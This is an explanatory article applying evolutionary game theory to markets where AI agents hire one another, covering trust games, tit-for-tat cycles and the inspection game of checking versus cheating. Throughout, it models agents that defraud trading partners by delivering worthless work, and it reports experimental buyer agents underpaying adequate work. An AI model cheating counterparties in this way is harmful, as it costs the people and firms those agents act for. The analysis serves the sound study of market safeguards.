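# Cycles of trust and exploitation among AI agents

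## What trust, exploitation and cycles mean in a population of agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that acts for a person or firm and chooses its own steps. Agents have begun to buy services from one another, and trading with strangers gives some of them a chance to cheat. In models from economics and evolutionary biology, honest dealing can last, collapse, or alternate with fraud across the population. The basic models are decades older than AI agents and fit them better in some respects than in others.

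On June 30, 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a marketplace where AI agents hire each other and settle the payments themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). Suppose a retailer's agent posts a job there to have a month of sales data analysed. A few agents it has never dealt with make offers, and it picks one. The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026) quotes OKX's announcement that agents "pay only when results are delivered". Complex jobs go through an escrow contract, code that holds the money until the results are delivered, while standardized services get instant payment for each call.

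The retailer's agent has very little reliable information about the agent it has picked. Selling agents have machine-readable profiles, such as the Agent Cards of Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that the skills listed there are only self-claims. Lawsuits are also a weak deterrent. *The Agent Economy* (2026) notes that nobody can sue an agent. The retailer might be able to sue the agent's owner, but would have to find the owner first.

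Payment on delivery doesn't always remove the need for trust. If the job is a computation that comes with a cryptographic proof of completion, a contract can verify the proof and release the money, so the two agents don't need to trust each other. An analysis of sales data has no such proof, so somebody has to judge it. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes an experimental market in which 25 language-model agents post tasks, choose contractors, inspect the results and decide what to pay. The buyers could recognise excellent work and obvious failures, but for work in between (a score above 0 but below 0.5, on a scale that ends at 1), the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16.

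Contractors are also at risk from buyers. The contract in that experiment guaranteed the contractor half of its bid and left the other half to the buyer's discretion, and buyers underpaid for 14% of the objectively adequate work. Telling the agents to be honest did not consistently reduce underpayment, which suggests bad judgement more than greed, though the contractor loses money in either case.

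Trust means risking a loss if the other side behaves badly, without first checking that it will behave well. Exploitation means profiting from another's trust by giving less than promised. An exploiter is an agent or strategy that relies on exploitation for its payoffs.

### One deal between strangers

The simplest model of the retailer's problem is the one-shot trust game. A truster (here the retailer's agent) decides whether to rely on a trustee (the agent it might hire), and the trustee then decides whether to deserve it. Abbass, Greenwood and Petraki (2015), in *The N-Player Trust Game and its Replicator Dynamics*, give a common version with these payoffs:

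| What happens | Truster gets | Trustee gets |
|---|---|---|
| The truster stays away | $5 | $5 |
| The truster trusts, the trustee is honest | $10 | $15 |
| The truster trusts, the trustee cheats | $0 | $25 |

Solving the game starts with the last move. A trustee that cares only about its own payoff and will never meet this truster again compares $15 with $25 and cheats. A truster that foresees this compares $0 with $5 and stays away. Both end up with $5, although an honest deal would have left both better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the argument to David Hume, who described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Neither helps the other, because the one who receives help first has no reason to return it, and both lose their harvests.

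Cheating does not reduce the players' combined payoff in this game, which is $25 whether or not the trustee is honest. The combined payoff falls to $10 when no deal happens. A low count of frauds in a market could therefore mean that sellers are honest or that buyers have stopped buying.

If a fraction *p* of trustees are honest, trusting earns $10*p* on average, which beats the $5 from not trusting when *p* exceeds one half. Repeated deals also change the trustee's incentives. Suppose each deal is followed by another with probability *d*, and a truster never returns to a trustee that has cheated it. Cheating then gains the trustee $10 once, but costs it $10 (the gap between $15 and $5) in every later round. Honesty therefore pays at least as well as cheating if *d* is at least one half. The retailer's agent cannot use the threat of lost future deals to deter a seller that it will probably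 never meet again.

When both sides can cheat at once, modellers use the prisoner's dilemma. For example, two agents might swap work, and each can deliver the real thing (cooperate) or something worthless (defect). With the conventional numbers, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent earns more by defecting whatever its partner does (5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects), but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Taking turns exploiting each other earns each agent an average of 2.5 a round, which is less than the 3 they get by both cooperating.

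### From two agents to a population

We cannot predict from this reasoning what a thousand agents will do, particularly if they do not reason about the game. Evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to explain animal behaviour, does not assume that agents look ahead. Each agent follows a strategy, a fixed rule for how to act, and strategies that earn more become more common. The state of the population is the share of agents that use each strategy.

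The standard rule for how shares change is the replicator equation. If a share $x_i$ of the population uses strategy *i*, which earns $f_i$ on average while the whole population averages $\bar f$, then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f).$$

Take a population of 90% cooperators and 10% defectors who meet at random and play the prisoner's dilemma once per meeting. Cooperators average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, defectors average 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6, and the population averages 2.89. The defectors' share therefore grows at a rate of

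$$0.1 \times (4.6 - 2.89) = 0.171.$$

We can also model the change in generations, multiplying each strategy's share by its payoff divided by the average payoff. The defectors' share then rises from 10% to 16%, 25%, 37% and 52% over four generations. Cooperators always earn less than defectors, so their share keeps falling until they are gone and everybody earns 1.

This is an invasion: a strategy that starts rare spreads because it earns more than the strategies around it. Mutation is whatever puts the rare strategy there to begin with. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone uses it. The formal test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) sets it out, writes $\pi(a \mid b)$ for what strategy *a* earns against strategy *b*. A strategy $\sigma$ is stable if, for every alternative $\mu$, one of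 two things holds:

- $\pi(\sigma \mid \sigma) > \pi(\mu \mid \sigma)$, so the newcomer does worse against the incumbents than they do against each other; or
- those two are equal, and $\pi(\sigma \mid \mu) > \pi(\mu \mid \mu)$, so the incumbents do better against the newcomer than it does against itself.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defection passes (1 > 0) and cooperation fails (3 < 5). The second condition covers the important case where a newcomer earns exactly what the incumbents earn. Selection doesn't act against such a newcomer, so it can become common by luck.

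Some games have no stable strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, paper can invade a population that always plays rock, scissors can invade paper, and rock can invade scissors. But a population can cycle even when it has a stable strategy. *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* analyses a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which always defecting passes the first test for stability against both of its rivals, yet the population keeps leaving that state and returning to it. The test only compares payoffs when a single rare newcomer appears, so one has to work out the dynamics to find out whether a finite population with a steady supply of mutants stays in one state.

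### What reproduction means for AI agents

The equation only requires that strategies which earn more become more common, and this can happen among agents for ordinary commercial reasons, even though they do not breed. An operator who sees one prompt earn more than another can copy it. A firm can deploy more copies of an agent that makes money and switch off one that loses it. A developer can replace an agent's underlying model, which changes much of the agent's conduct. Mutation can be a rewritten prompt, a new tool, or an outsider with a new scam.

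Liu and colleagues built such a rule into their market. Every six rounds, the system removed the poorest agent and copied the wealthiest, including its model and skills. When they made this selection for wealth six times faster, replacing three agents every three rounds, the quality of the work and the agents' wealth fell sharply.

Simulations of social learning use a looser version. In *The rise and fall of cooperation through reputation and group polarization*, one randomly chosen agent at a time reconsiders its strategy. It adopts a random strategy with some fixed probability, and otherwise copies another agent, favouring those that have done well. Operators who watch each other's results would behave roughly this way.

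The analogy is weakest where the mathematics assumes that newcomers are rare, as mutants usually are in biology. A stable strategy has an invasion barrier, a share of the population below which any newcomer earns less than the incumbents and dies out. Consider a joint project that pays two agents 4 each if both do their part. An agent that works alone always gets 3, and an agent whose partner works alone gets 0 for joining in. If a share *e* of agents work alone, joining in earns 4(1 − *e*) on average, which beats 3 only while *e* is below one quarter. If ten agents in a hundred switch to working alone, selection will reverse the change. But if thirty run on the same model, an update that makes the model work alone pushes the population past the barrier all at once.

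The equation's assumption that agents meet at random is also doubtful. Agents in the *Diagon* market formed two-way trading relationships far more often than the roughly 8% expected by chance. An exploiter in such a market meets a narrower set of victims than it would if meetings were random, and they are more likely to remember it.

The speed of AI agents probably matters too. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observe in *Virtual Agent Economies* that autonomous systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, often too fast for humans to oversee in real time. Copying successful agents may be slower than trading, because an operator has to notice which ones make money, but operators can automate that too. A rise and fall of fraud that takes years among human traders could in principle take days among AI agents.

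### What counts as a cycle

A cycle is a repeated rise and fall of exploitation in which each phase causes the next. As exploiters spread, they must create the conditions that reduce their numbers, and their scarcity must then lead to their return. Several other patterns can look much the same on a chart.

A single collapse of trust is the pattern most easily mistaken for a cycle, because the first half of each is identical. Abbass and colleagues extended the trust game to a large population with three kinds of player. Trusters hand over money. Honest trustees multiply it and return as much as they keep, while dishonest trustees keep everything and get a larger multiple. Without dishonest trustees, the population settles at a mix of trusters and honest trustees, with about 45% trusters when the honest multiple is 6. With even a few dishonest trustees, the share of trusters falls to zero under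 the replicator equation. Everyone then earns nothing, so no strategy does better than any other and the shares stop changing. Some honest trustees remain, but nobody is left to give them money. *Evolution of trust in structured populations* (2023) reports the same outcome in a two-player version, and *Inter-role reciprocity in evolutionary trust game on square lattices* (2025) finds that trust inevitably dies out when trusters and trustees meet at random. Each step of the decline causes the next, as in a cycle, but nothing brings the trusters back.

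A population can also settle into a steady mix of honest and dishonest agents. The classic model is the hawk-dove game, in which hawks fight over a prize worth *V*, doves share it or retreat, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by *C*. If *C* exceeds *V*, the population settles at a fraction *V*/*C* of hawks. Above that fraction, hawks earn less than doves, so their share falls. Fraud at such a point is permanent and roughly constant. After a shock, the share of dishonest agents may overshoot a few times before settling, and a short record of those swings would be hard to tell from a lasting cycle.

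Chance also changes the share of exploiters. If each new generation of 25 agents copied the last one at random, regardless of earnings, an exploiter share of 50% would typically move by about 10 percentage points per generation. Among 10,000 agents, it would move by about half a point. Small experimental markets will therefore show rises and falls caused by chance alone.

Finally, something outside the market can drive the wave. Suppose inexperienced buyers flood in every December, and fraud rises with them. The phases come in the same order each year, but last year's fraud did not cause this year's. Bursts of activity in agent registries call for similar caution. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, tracked sign-ups to ERC-8004, a public system of registries for agents' identities and reputations on several blockchains. Ethereum had more than 13,000 registrations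 on launch day, followed by a rapid decline. Base, another of the blockchains, had a spike at launch and a second surge in April, but two peaks in a few months, one of them at launch, are not evidence of a cycle.

Repetition is therefore the weakest of the signs, though a claim of a cycle requires it. In *Cooperation under Indirect Reciprocity and Imitative Trust*, average payoffs keep moving between 0 and a maximum of 45 over thousands of simulated generations, which a single collapse could hardly explain. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* stresses that simulations must run long enough for cycles to appear. By that standard, the main *Diagon* runs, at 24 rounds with one replacement every six, are much too short to show whether trust and exploitation cycle.

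A fixed order of phases is better evidence. The population in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* goes from constant defection to tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move), then to unconditional cooperation, and back to defection. Chance can affect when each change comes, but random drift would not repeatedly produce the same sequence.

The strongest sign of a cycle is evidence that each phase causes the next. In the polarization model, defectors can invade a mostly cooperative population only after it has given way to a type of agent that splits it into camps. A researcher can test for this kind of causation in a simulated market by holding the buyers' behaviour constant. A cycle that depends on their reactions should then stop, while the December wave will still return. Researchers can rarely run such an experiment on real fraud, so they have to rely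 on the order and timing of recorded events.

In the bare trust game, trust cannot recover once it collapses, so a cycle needs something else to make trusting worthwhile again. One candidate is reputation, which is what possible partners can learn of an agent's past conduct. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats reputation as a kind of capital. A good record attracts future business that an agent may lose by cheating, but it also gives the agent access to more of other people's money. The other candidate is checking, which means using resources to learn whether a partner is honest before relying on it. Checking is more worthwhile when exploiters are more common, so the amount of checking and the amount of fraud can each push the other up or down.

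## How reciprocal cooperation wears away its own defences

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can defend themselves without public reputations or checks beforehand. Each can remember what its partner did last time and respond in kind. Tit-for-tat is the simplest version of this strategy, and a partner that always cheats can exploit it only once. But the defence is useful only while there are cheats around. Once they have gone, an agent that drops it does just as well as one that keeps it, or slightly better.

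The model in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* follows this process through a full cycle. A finite population contains defectors, tit-for-tat agents and unconditional cooperators. Strategies that earn more leave more copies, and occasionally a copy mutates into one of the other two strategies, with equal probability. The model also subtracts a small amount from tit-for-tat's payoff. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2014) explain in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that a tit-for-tat player has to interpret the other side's last move before responding, while the other two strategies can ignore it. For an AI agent, the deduction might represent the computation needed to keep and read a record of each partner.

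### One turn of the cycle

Suppose two agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma whenever they meet, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and tit-for-tat costs 0.5 per meeting. The agent named on the left then earns:

| | Against a defector | Against tit-for-tat | Against an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 10 | 14 | 50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 8.5 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 0 | 30 | 30 |

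Start with defectors only. A lone tit-for-tat agent loses the first round of every meeting and ends up with 8.5, while the defectors get 10 from each other. But two tit-for-tat agents that meet get 29.5 each, so the strategy does better as it becomes more common. If tit-for-tat agents make up a share *y* of the population, they earn more than defectors when

$$8.5(1-y) + 29.5y > 10(1-y) + 14y,$$

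which means when *y* exceeds about 9%. Beyond that point they spread until the defectors are gone.

Now an unconditional cooperator appears. It earns 30 from everyone it meets, against 29.5 for tit-for-tat, which gives up 0.5 to maintain a defence it doesn't need while nobody defects. The advantage is so small that, if each strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff, unconditional cooperators need about 260 generations to go from 1% of the population to 44%.

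That is roughly where defectors can return. A defector earns 14 from a tit-for-tat agent and 50 from an unconditional cooperator, so its average depends on how many agents have stopped retaliating. Below about 44% unconditional cooperators, a new defector earns less than the population average and dies out. Above that, it spreads, and the collapse is much faster than the build-up. In a population made up almost entirely of unconditional cooperators, defectors go from 1% to a majority in nine generations.

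During the 260 generations before the defectors return, every agent cooperates in every round, even as the population becomes vulnerable to attack. Records of past deals don't show this change, because tit-for-tat agents and unconditional cooperators behave identically until somebody cheats them. If an operator's agent has a rule against working with anyone who has cheated it, and the rule has not fired for a year, deleting it will look like a harmless saving, and for that one operator it may well be. A market without fraud could therefore be one where agents reliably retaliate or one where most no longer do. Someone would have to cheat on purpose and watch the response to find out which.

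### Where the population spends its time

Returning from defection to tit-for-tat is harder. The first few tit-for-tat agents earn less than the defectors around them, so in an infinitely large population without mutation they would never reach the 9% they need. In a finite population, they can reach it by luck. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues showed in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004) that a single player using a strategy like tit-for-tat can take over a population of defectors more often than it would by chance alone.

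How often depends on how closely agents follow success. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, use a convenient rule in which an agent that earns *s* looks at a random other agent that earns *s′*, and copies it with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sigma(s'-s)}}.$$

The number $\sigma$ is the strength of selection. At zero, agents copy with probability 1/2 regardless of earnings, and at high values they almost always copy whoever earns more.

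Consider a population of 100 agents that follows this rule with $\sigma = 0.01$ and the payoffs in the table (averaged over the agents they can meet), where mutations are so rare that each one either takes over or disappears before the next. A single tit-for-tat agent takes over a population of defectors 2.3% of the time, compared with 1% for a mutant with no advantage or disadvantage. A single defector takes over a tit-for-tat population only about once in 39,000 attempts. In practice, defectors return after unconditional cooperators have replaced tit-for-tat. A single unconditional cooperator takes over a tit-for-tat population 1.3% of the time, and a single defector then takes over the cooperators 18% of the time.

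The payoff penalty for playing tit-for-tat contributes surprisingly little to its replacement by unconditional cooperators. Without the penalty, nothing would select for keeping this defence, and unconditional cooperators would still take over 1% of the time through neutral drift, the random change in shares when strategies earn the same.

From these probabilities one can work out how long the population spends in each state:

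| Strength of selection | Chance of copying an agent that earns 20 more | Time as tit-for-tat | Time as defectors | Time as unconditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55% | 63% | 33% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 35% | 63% | 2% |
| 1 | nearly 100% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The first row resembles a result in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*. Always defecting is the only evolutionarily stable strategy in that model, but the population can spend practically all its time at tit-for-tat because it returns to it faster than it leaves.

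In the last row, agents copy success almost without error. The small initial losses of tit-for-tat are then enough to eliminate it nearly every time, and the population keeps defecting. This matters for AI agents because operators with good data on earnings may copy the highest earners very reliably, which would make recovery from a collapse slower.

The choice of these three strategies also biases the result toward cooperation. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, object that two of the three are cooperative, which gives cooperation an unfair head start when selection is weak. They think the model illustrates cycles well but is a problematic explanation of why cooperation evolves. When they include every strategy that reacts to the partner's last move, the level of cooperation falls modestly.

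The assumption about mutation seems to matter more. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2012), by the same two researchers, defines eight strategies by whether they cooperate on the first move, after the partner cooperates, and after the partner defects. Tit-for-tat is the most common strategy over a wide range of selection strengths if any strategy can mutate into any other. If a mutation can change only one of the three choices, defectors overtake tit-for-tat at a much lower selection strength.

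Edits to an agent's instructions are probably closer to the one-choice version, which would make the defence easier to lose than to gain. A tit-for-tat agent becomes an unconditional cooperator with one change, when it stops responding to defection, but a defector needs two changes to become a tit-for-tat agent.

### Whether a better strategy could end the cycle

*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that if the game lasts long enough on average, no strategy, however sophisticated, can resist every sequence of invasions. For each strategy, some newcomer earns exactly as much, spreads by drift, and allows a third strategy to invade that could not have done so alone. García and van Veelen, who proved this, call it an indirect invasion. With tit-for-tat, the newcomer is the unconditional cooperator, and the third strategy is defection.

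Defection has the same weakness. Suppose a game lasts four rounds on average and cheating a cooperator earns 4, with the other payoffs as before. "Suspicious" tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies its partner, enters a population of defectors. It always defects against them, so it earns the same 4 per game as they do, and its share of the population can grow by chance. Then an agent arrives that cooperates in the first two rounds and copies its partner after that. It earns only 2.25 against a defector but 9 against a suspicious agent, which returns its cooperation from the second round onwards. Once suspicious agents exceed about 26% of the population, the newcomer earns more than 4 on average and cooperation returns.

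García and van Veelen put no limit on how complicated a strategy could become in their simulations, and populations of 512 and 1,024 still moved between cooperation and defection. The theorem doesn't establish how long each state lasts, though. Cooperation might last ten generations or ten million, depending on which mutations arise, and anyone running a market would care mainly about that difference.

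The cycle does not depend on chance either. Toupo and colleagues studied an infinitely large population, where chance averages out. Without mutation, defectors eventually replace costly tit-for-tat permanently. The researchers then allowed mutation in one direction at a time, for example from tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation. For each of the six possible directions, some combinations of mutation rate and cost produced a lasting cycle, with the strategies always following one another in the same order. Other combinations led to permanent defection or a steady mixture of strategies. Even where tit-for-tat mutations can produce a cycle, a population that starts too close to full defection can stay there.

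The swings can be irregular. Nowak and Sigmund, in *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation* (1993), simulated mixtures of strategies that respond to the outcome of the previous round. With a small, steady supply of mutants, the level of cooperation sometimes rose and fell periodically and sometimes varied chaotically. Chaos here means irregular movement that follows fixed rules, without any randomness, and in which tiny differences at the start lead to large ones later. An analyst looking for a regular period in such a record could wrongly conclude that there was no cycle.

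### Cycles between two agents that learn

All of these models need a population in which some strategies replace others. Galla (2011), in *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning*, obtained similar swings with only two players, who are never replaced. Each player scores the three strategies by what each would have earned against the opponent's past choices, giving more weight to recent choices. The players choose high-scoring strategies more often, but not always.

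If the players forget nothing and watch very many of their opponent's choices before each adjustment, they converge on defection. With a suitable rate of forgetting, they instead settle on a mixture of all three strategies. Forgetting works much as mutation does in a population. But if players who forget see only ten choices before each adjustment, they keep swinging between cooperation and defection.

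A small sample gives each player a slightly wrong estimate of its opponent. Both players react, overshoot and gradually come back. With perfect information these oscillations would die away, but the next sampling error restarts them before they do. Their size is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so observing a hundred times as many choices makes them a tenth as large. At some rates of forgetting, however, Galla found cycles even with perfect samples.

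This route may suit AI agents better than the evolutionary one, since an agent can revise its approach to a partner after a few deals without being replaced. It also suggests an easy remedy: react less to each new observation. But an agent that waits for a thousand observations will be slow to notice that its partner has started cheating.

### When success raises the stakes

So far the payoffs have stayed fixed while the strategies changed. In a working market, agents that trust each other would presumably take on larger jobs. Stewart and Plotkin let the payoffs evolve too. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs an agent *C* and gives its partner a benefit *B*. Agents can inherit changes in these amounts, but a bigger benefit comes with a bigger cost. Their main simulation starts with *B* = 3 and *C* = 1 and keeps to the line

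$$B = 1.25C + 1.75.$$

Early on, most agents cooperate with their own kind, so selection favours anything that raises the gain from mutual cooperation, *B* − *C*. By the time *C* reaches 10, *B* is 14.25, and the gain has risen from 2 to 4.25. But the ratio of benefit to cost has fallen from 3 to about 1.4. A defector that gets the benefit without bearing the cost used to earn 1.5 times as much as each agent in a cooperating pair, and now earns about 3.4 times as much. Cooperation collapses even though the gain from it is higher than ever, and average payoffs often fall as well.

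Nothing in that version of the model brings cooperation back after it collapses. Stewart and Plotkin also tried letting victims recover part of the benefit they lose to a defector. As victims recovered more, the game stopped being a prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating with a defector became better than defecting in return. The population ended up alternating between cooperation and defection from one round to the next, so trust was hardly restored.

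The collapse depends on the link between cost and benefit. When benefits rose and costs stayed the same, cooperation remained stable. When costs rose faster than benefits, selection pushed the stakes down, and cooperation became more common but yielded less. The danger is therefore specific to growth in which each side risks more for every extra unit it stands to gain. Larger jobs with more of the work or money up front would fit, but more efficient tools that make the same job more valuable would not.

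### What slows the cycle or stops it

Since tit-for-tat fades because nobody tests it, a small steady supply of defectors should help preserve it. In the ten-round example, let defectors stay at a share *x* of the population. Tit-for-tat then earns more than unconditional cooperation when

$$8.5x + 29.5(1-x) > 30(1-x),$$

which holds when *x* is above about 5.6%. A market that holds cheating at 6% would keep its defences, and one that drives it to zero would start to lose them. Mutation is one source of such defectors, and Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) report in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* that it can raise the overall level of cooperation.

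Mistakes by honest agents weaken tit-for-tat, even though they give it something to retaliate against. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, added occasional errors to the three-strategy model. When one of two tit-for-tat agents defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they can go on punishing each other until another error interrupts them. In a very long game, their average payoff drops from 3 a round to 2.25. An unconditional cooperator paired with tit-for-tat still gets almost 3, so its advantage, previously tiny, becomes large. As a result, a large population with rare mutations defects nearly all the time.

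Errors do help a different strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a payoff of 1 or 0. Two agents using it recover from an accidental defection after a single round of mutual defection. If one of them defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, it gets 5 and keeps defecting. Unconditional cooperators therefore can't drift into the population unnoticed, because ordinary mistakes expose them. This protection is slightly uncomfortable because it depends on the agents' readiness to exploit anyone who doesn't fight back.

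Win-stay, lose-shift is also vulnerable, because a defector can exploit it every second round. Whether it survives depends on the ratio of benefit (*B*) to cost (*C*). A defector averages *B*/2 a round against it, while two win-stay, lose-shift agents get *B* − *C* each, which is more only when *B* exceeds 2*C*. Imhof and colleagues found that when tit-for-tat is also present, win-stay, lose-shift prevails in a large population under exactly this condition. Without tit-for-tat to displace the defectors first, the ratio has to exceed 3 even when selection is weak.

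With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the protection fails because a defector playing against win-stay, lose-shift alternates between 5 and 1. It averages 3, the same as each of two win-stay, lose-shift agents playing together, and any errors give the defector the advantage. Rising stakes can also remove the protection. On Stewart and Plotkin's line, the benefit-to-cost ratio falls to 2 when the cost is only 2.33, well before mutual cooperation stops being profitable.

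Forgiveness is another way to repair accidental defections. Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after cooperation and forgives a defection with probability *q*. A permanent defector then earns an average of *qB* per round, while an agent that cooperates earns *B* − *C*. The defector earns less than the cooperator only while *q* is below 1 − *C*/*B*. This limit is two thirds when the benefit is 3 and the cost is 1, and about 30% when the benefit is 14.25 and the cost is 10.

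Imhof and colleagues tested generous agents numerically in a population of 10,000, with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. When these agents forgave a tenth of defections, they made up 67% of the population in the long run and defectors made up 30%. When they forgave half, which is right at the limit, their share fell to 6% and defectors rose to 89%. Some forgiveness helps a good deal, but too much provides little defence against defectors.

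Generosity also makes it harder for cooperation to recover once defectors have taken over. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* studies a version of the cycle in which agents base their decisions on reputation. The order is much the same: discriminating cooperators give way to unconditional ones, which give way to defectors. Generosity makes the first step less likely, but it also makes discriminating cooperators worse at displacing defectors. Under one of the rules for judging others, the net effect was a small rise in the discriminators' share, from 24.3% to 27.4%. The population was still most likely to settle at unconditional defection.

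Stopping the cycle is not always good. *Mistakes can stabilise the dynamics of rock-paper-scissors games* (Kleshnina, Streipert and colleagues, 2021) shows that errors can break a cyclic relationship and leave a single surviving strategy. In the three-strategy model with errors, defection dominates.

The last influence is who meets whom. In *Direct Reciprocity in Spatial Populations Enhances R-Reciprocity As Well As ST-Reciprocity*, Miyaji, Tanimoto and colleagues (2013) combined spatial structure with strategies that remember one round. Cooperation dominated even when the temptation to defect was strong. *A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover* places agents on a grid, where each site adopts the highest-scoring strategy in its neighbourhood. In a run without errors, defectors invaded briefly before tit-for-tat became predominant. Most error-free runs stopped changing after a few tens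 of iterations.

The ten-round example suggests that a little clustering makes recovery much easier but does little for a population that has already lost its defences. Suppose that a rare newcomer has a fraction *r* of its meetings with its own kind and the rest with the majority. A tit-for-tat agent among defectors needs an *r* of only about 7% to earn more than they do. To keep defectors out of a population of unconditional cooperators, *r* would have to exceed 50%, so that defectors spent most of their meetings cheating each other. An AI agent that can search an entire registry for partners has no neighbours in the sense of these models, although regular trading partners could produce some of the same clustering.

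## How the cost of checking makes fraud rise and fall

Tit-for-tat doesn't protect a buyer from a seller it will never meet again. The buyer can still check the work before relying on it, for example by rerunning part of a data analysis before it pays. But checking takes time or money on every deal, and the buyer gains nothing from it when the seller is honest. Once most sellers are honest, buyers do better by not checking, which is what trust means here. If enough buyers stop checking, cheating becomes profitable.

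### The two thresholds

Suppose many buyers and sellers meet at random. A seller is honest or cheats, and a buyer checks or trusts. Checking costs the buyer 1 and always exposes a cheat in time to avoid the loss. Trusting a cheat costs the buyer 10. If a share *x* of sellers cheat, a buyer that trusts loses 10*x* on average, so checking pays only when

$$10x > 1,$$

which means when more than 10% of sellers cheat.

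A seller earns 4 from an honest deal, 6 from cheating a buyer that trusts it, and 0 if the buyer checks and catches it. If a share *y* of buyers check, cheating earns 6(1 − *y*) on average. Honesty earns more when

$$4 > 6(1-y),$$

which means when more than a third of buyers check.

If every seller were honest, buyers would stop checking, and sellers would then start to cheat. Nobody gains by switching only when 10% of sellers cheat and a third of buyers check. Game theorists call this state an equilibrium and the set-up the inspection game, usually described with police and criminals in place of buyers and sellers. The share of each group that cheats or checks at equilibrium depends only on the other group's payoffs.

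### The four phases

A market that starts anywhere else will circle this point. In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) derive the movement from a simple copying rule. Each agent compares its last payoff with that of a random agent on its own side of the market, and if the other did better, it switches with a probability proportional to the gap. In very large populations of equal size, and with a suitable unit of time, this gives the replicator equations

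$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(2-6y), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = y(1-y)(10x-1).$$

The term 2 − 6*y* is what a seller gains by cheating instead of being honest, and 10*x* − 1 is what a buyer gains by checking instead of trusting. Starting with 5% of sellers cheating and a third of buyers checking, the market goes through these phases:

| Phase | Sellers who cheat | Buyers who check |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud is rare, so buyers stop checking, and cheating becomes profitable | rise from 5% to 10% | fall from 33% to 22% |
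| Buyers start checking again, but too few to deter sellers | rise from 10% to 17% | rise from 22% to 33% |
| Cheating no longer pays, but fraud is still common enough to justify checks | fall from 17% to 10% | rise from 33% to 46% |
| Checks are no longer worth their cost, but enough remain to deter sellers | fall from 10% to 5% | fall from 46% to 33% |

Then the first phase begins again. Anyone who records checks can see when buyers stop checking, whereas the replacement of tit-for-tat by unconditional cooperators leaves no visible trace. The record helps show whether fraud is rising or falling, because the fraud rate passes through 10% twice in every cycle, on the way up when 22% of buyers are checking and on the way down when 46% are.

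### What decides whether the swings last

Under these equations, the quantity

$$x(1-x)^9\,y^2(1-y)^4$$

never changes, so the market returns exactly to where it started and repeats the same loop forever. A market that starts closer to the equilibrium makes a smaller loop, and one that starts further away makes a larger one. Nothing pulls it inward or pushes it outward. Such a fine balance depends on very large populations, up-to-date information and this particular way of copying, and a small change in any of them can upset it.

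Changing the copying rule can make the market settle. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, compared two rules in a simpler game with the same circular structure. If agents compare themselves with one random peer, large populations follow the closed loops described above. If agents reproduce in proportion to their payoff relative to their population's average, the loops become inward spirals. The second rule divides the speed of change by the average payoff, so whichever side is losing adapts faster. In the checking game, this would make buyers react quickly while sellers are profiting from fraud, which would end each rise in fraud sooner.

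Traulsen and colleagues found that chance pushes the market outward under the first rule in any finite population, although the effect shrinks as the population grows. Under the second rule, chance pushes it outward only when the population is below a critical size. If no new strategies enter, the outward spiral ends when one strategy disappears from one side of the market.

In *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), crime also settles at a stable intermediate level because a single inspector observes the current crime rate and immediately makes its best response. A platform with live figures on fraud might come close to being such an inspector, but thousands of separate buyers, each learning from its own bad deals, would not.

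Waves of crime can persist when people deal only with their neighbours. *Understanding recurrent crime as system-immanent collective behavior* (2013) uses a version of the model with this restriction and adds ordinary people, who neither commit crimes nor inspect. When the cost of inspection and the temptation to offend are low or moderate, criminals, ordinary people and inspectors replace one another in a cycle, which causes repeated outbreaks of crime.

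Agents who pursue higher payoffs are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sigmund's survey *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2003) reports that every reasonable adjustment process fails to reach one in some games. Predicting whether a particular market will cycle therefore requires knowing how its operators change their agents as well as what the agents earn.

### Late information

Buyers rarely know the current fraud rate. They may learn of fraud only after a dispute ends or a bad analysis has led to a bad decision. If their information is late, they keep reducing their checks after fraud has passed 10%, and continue checking after it has fallen back below that level.

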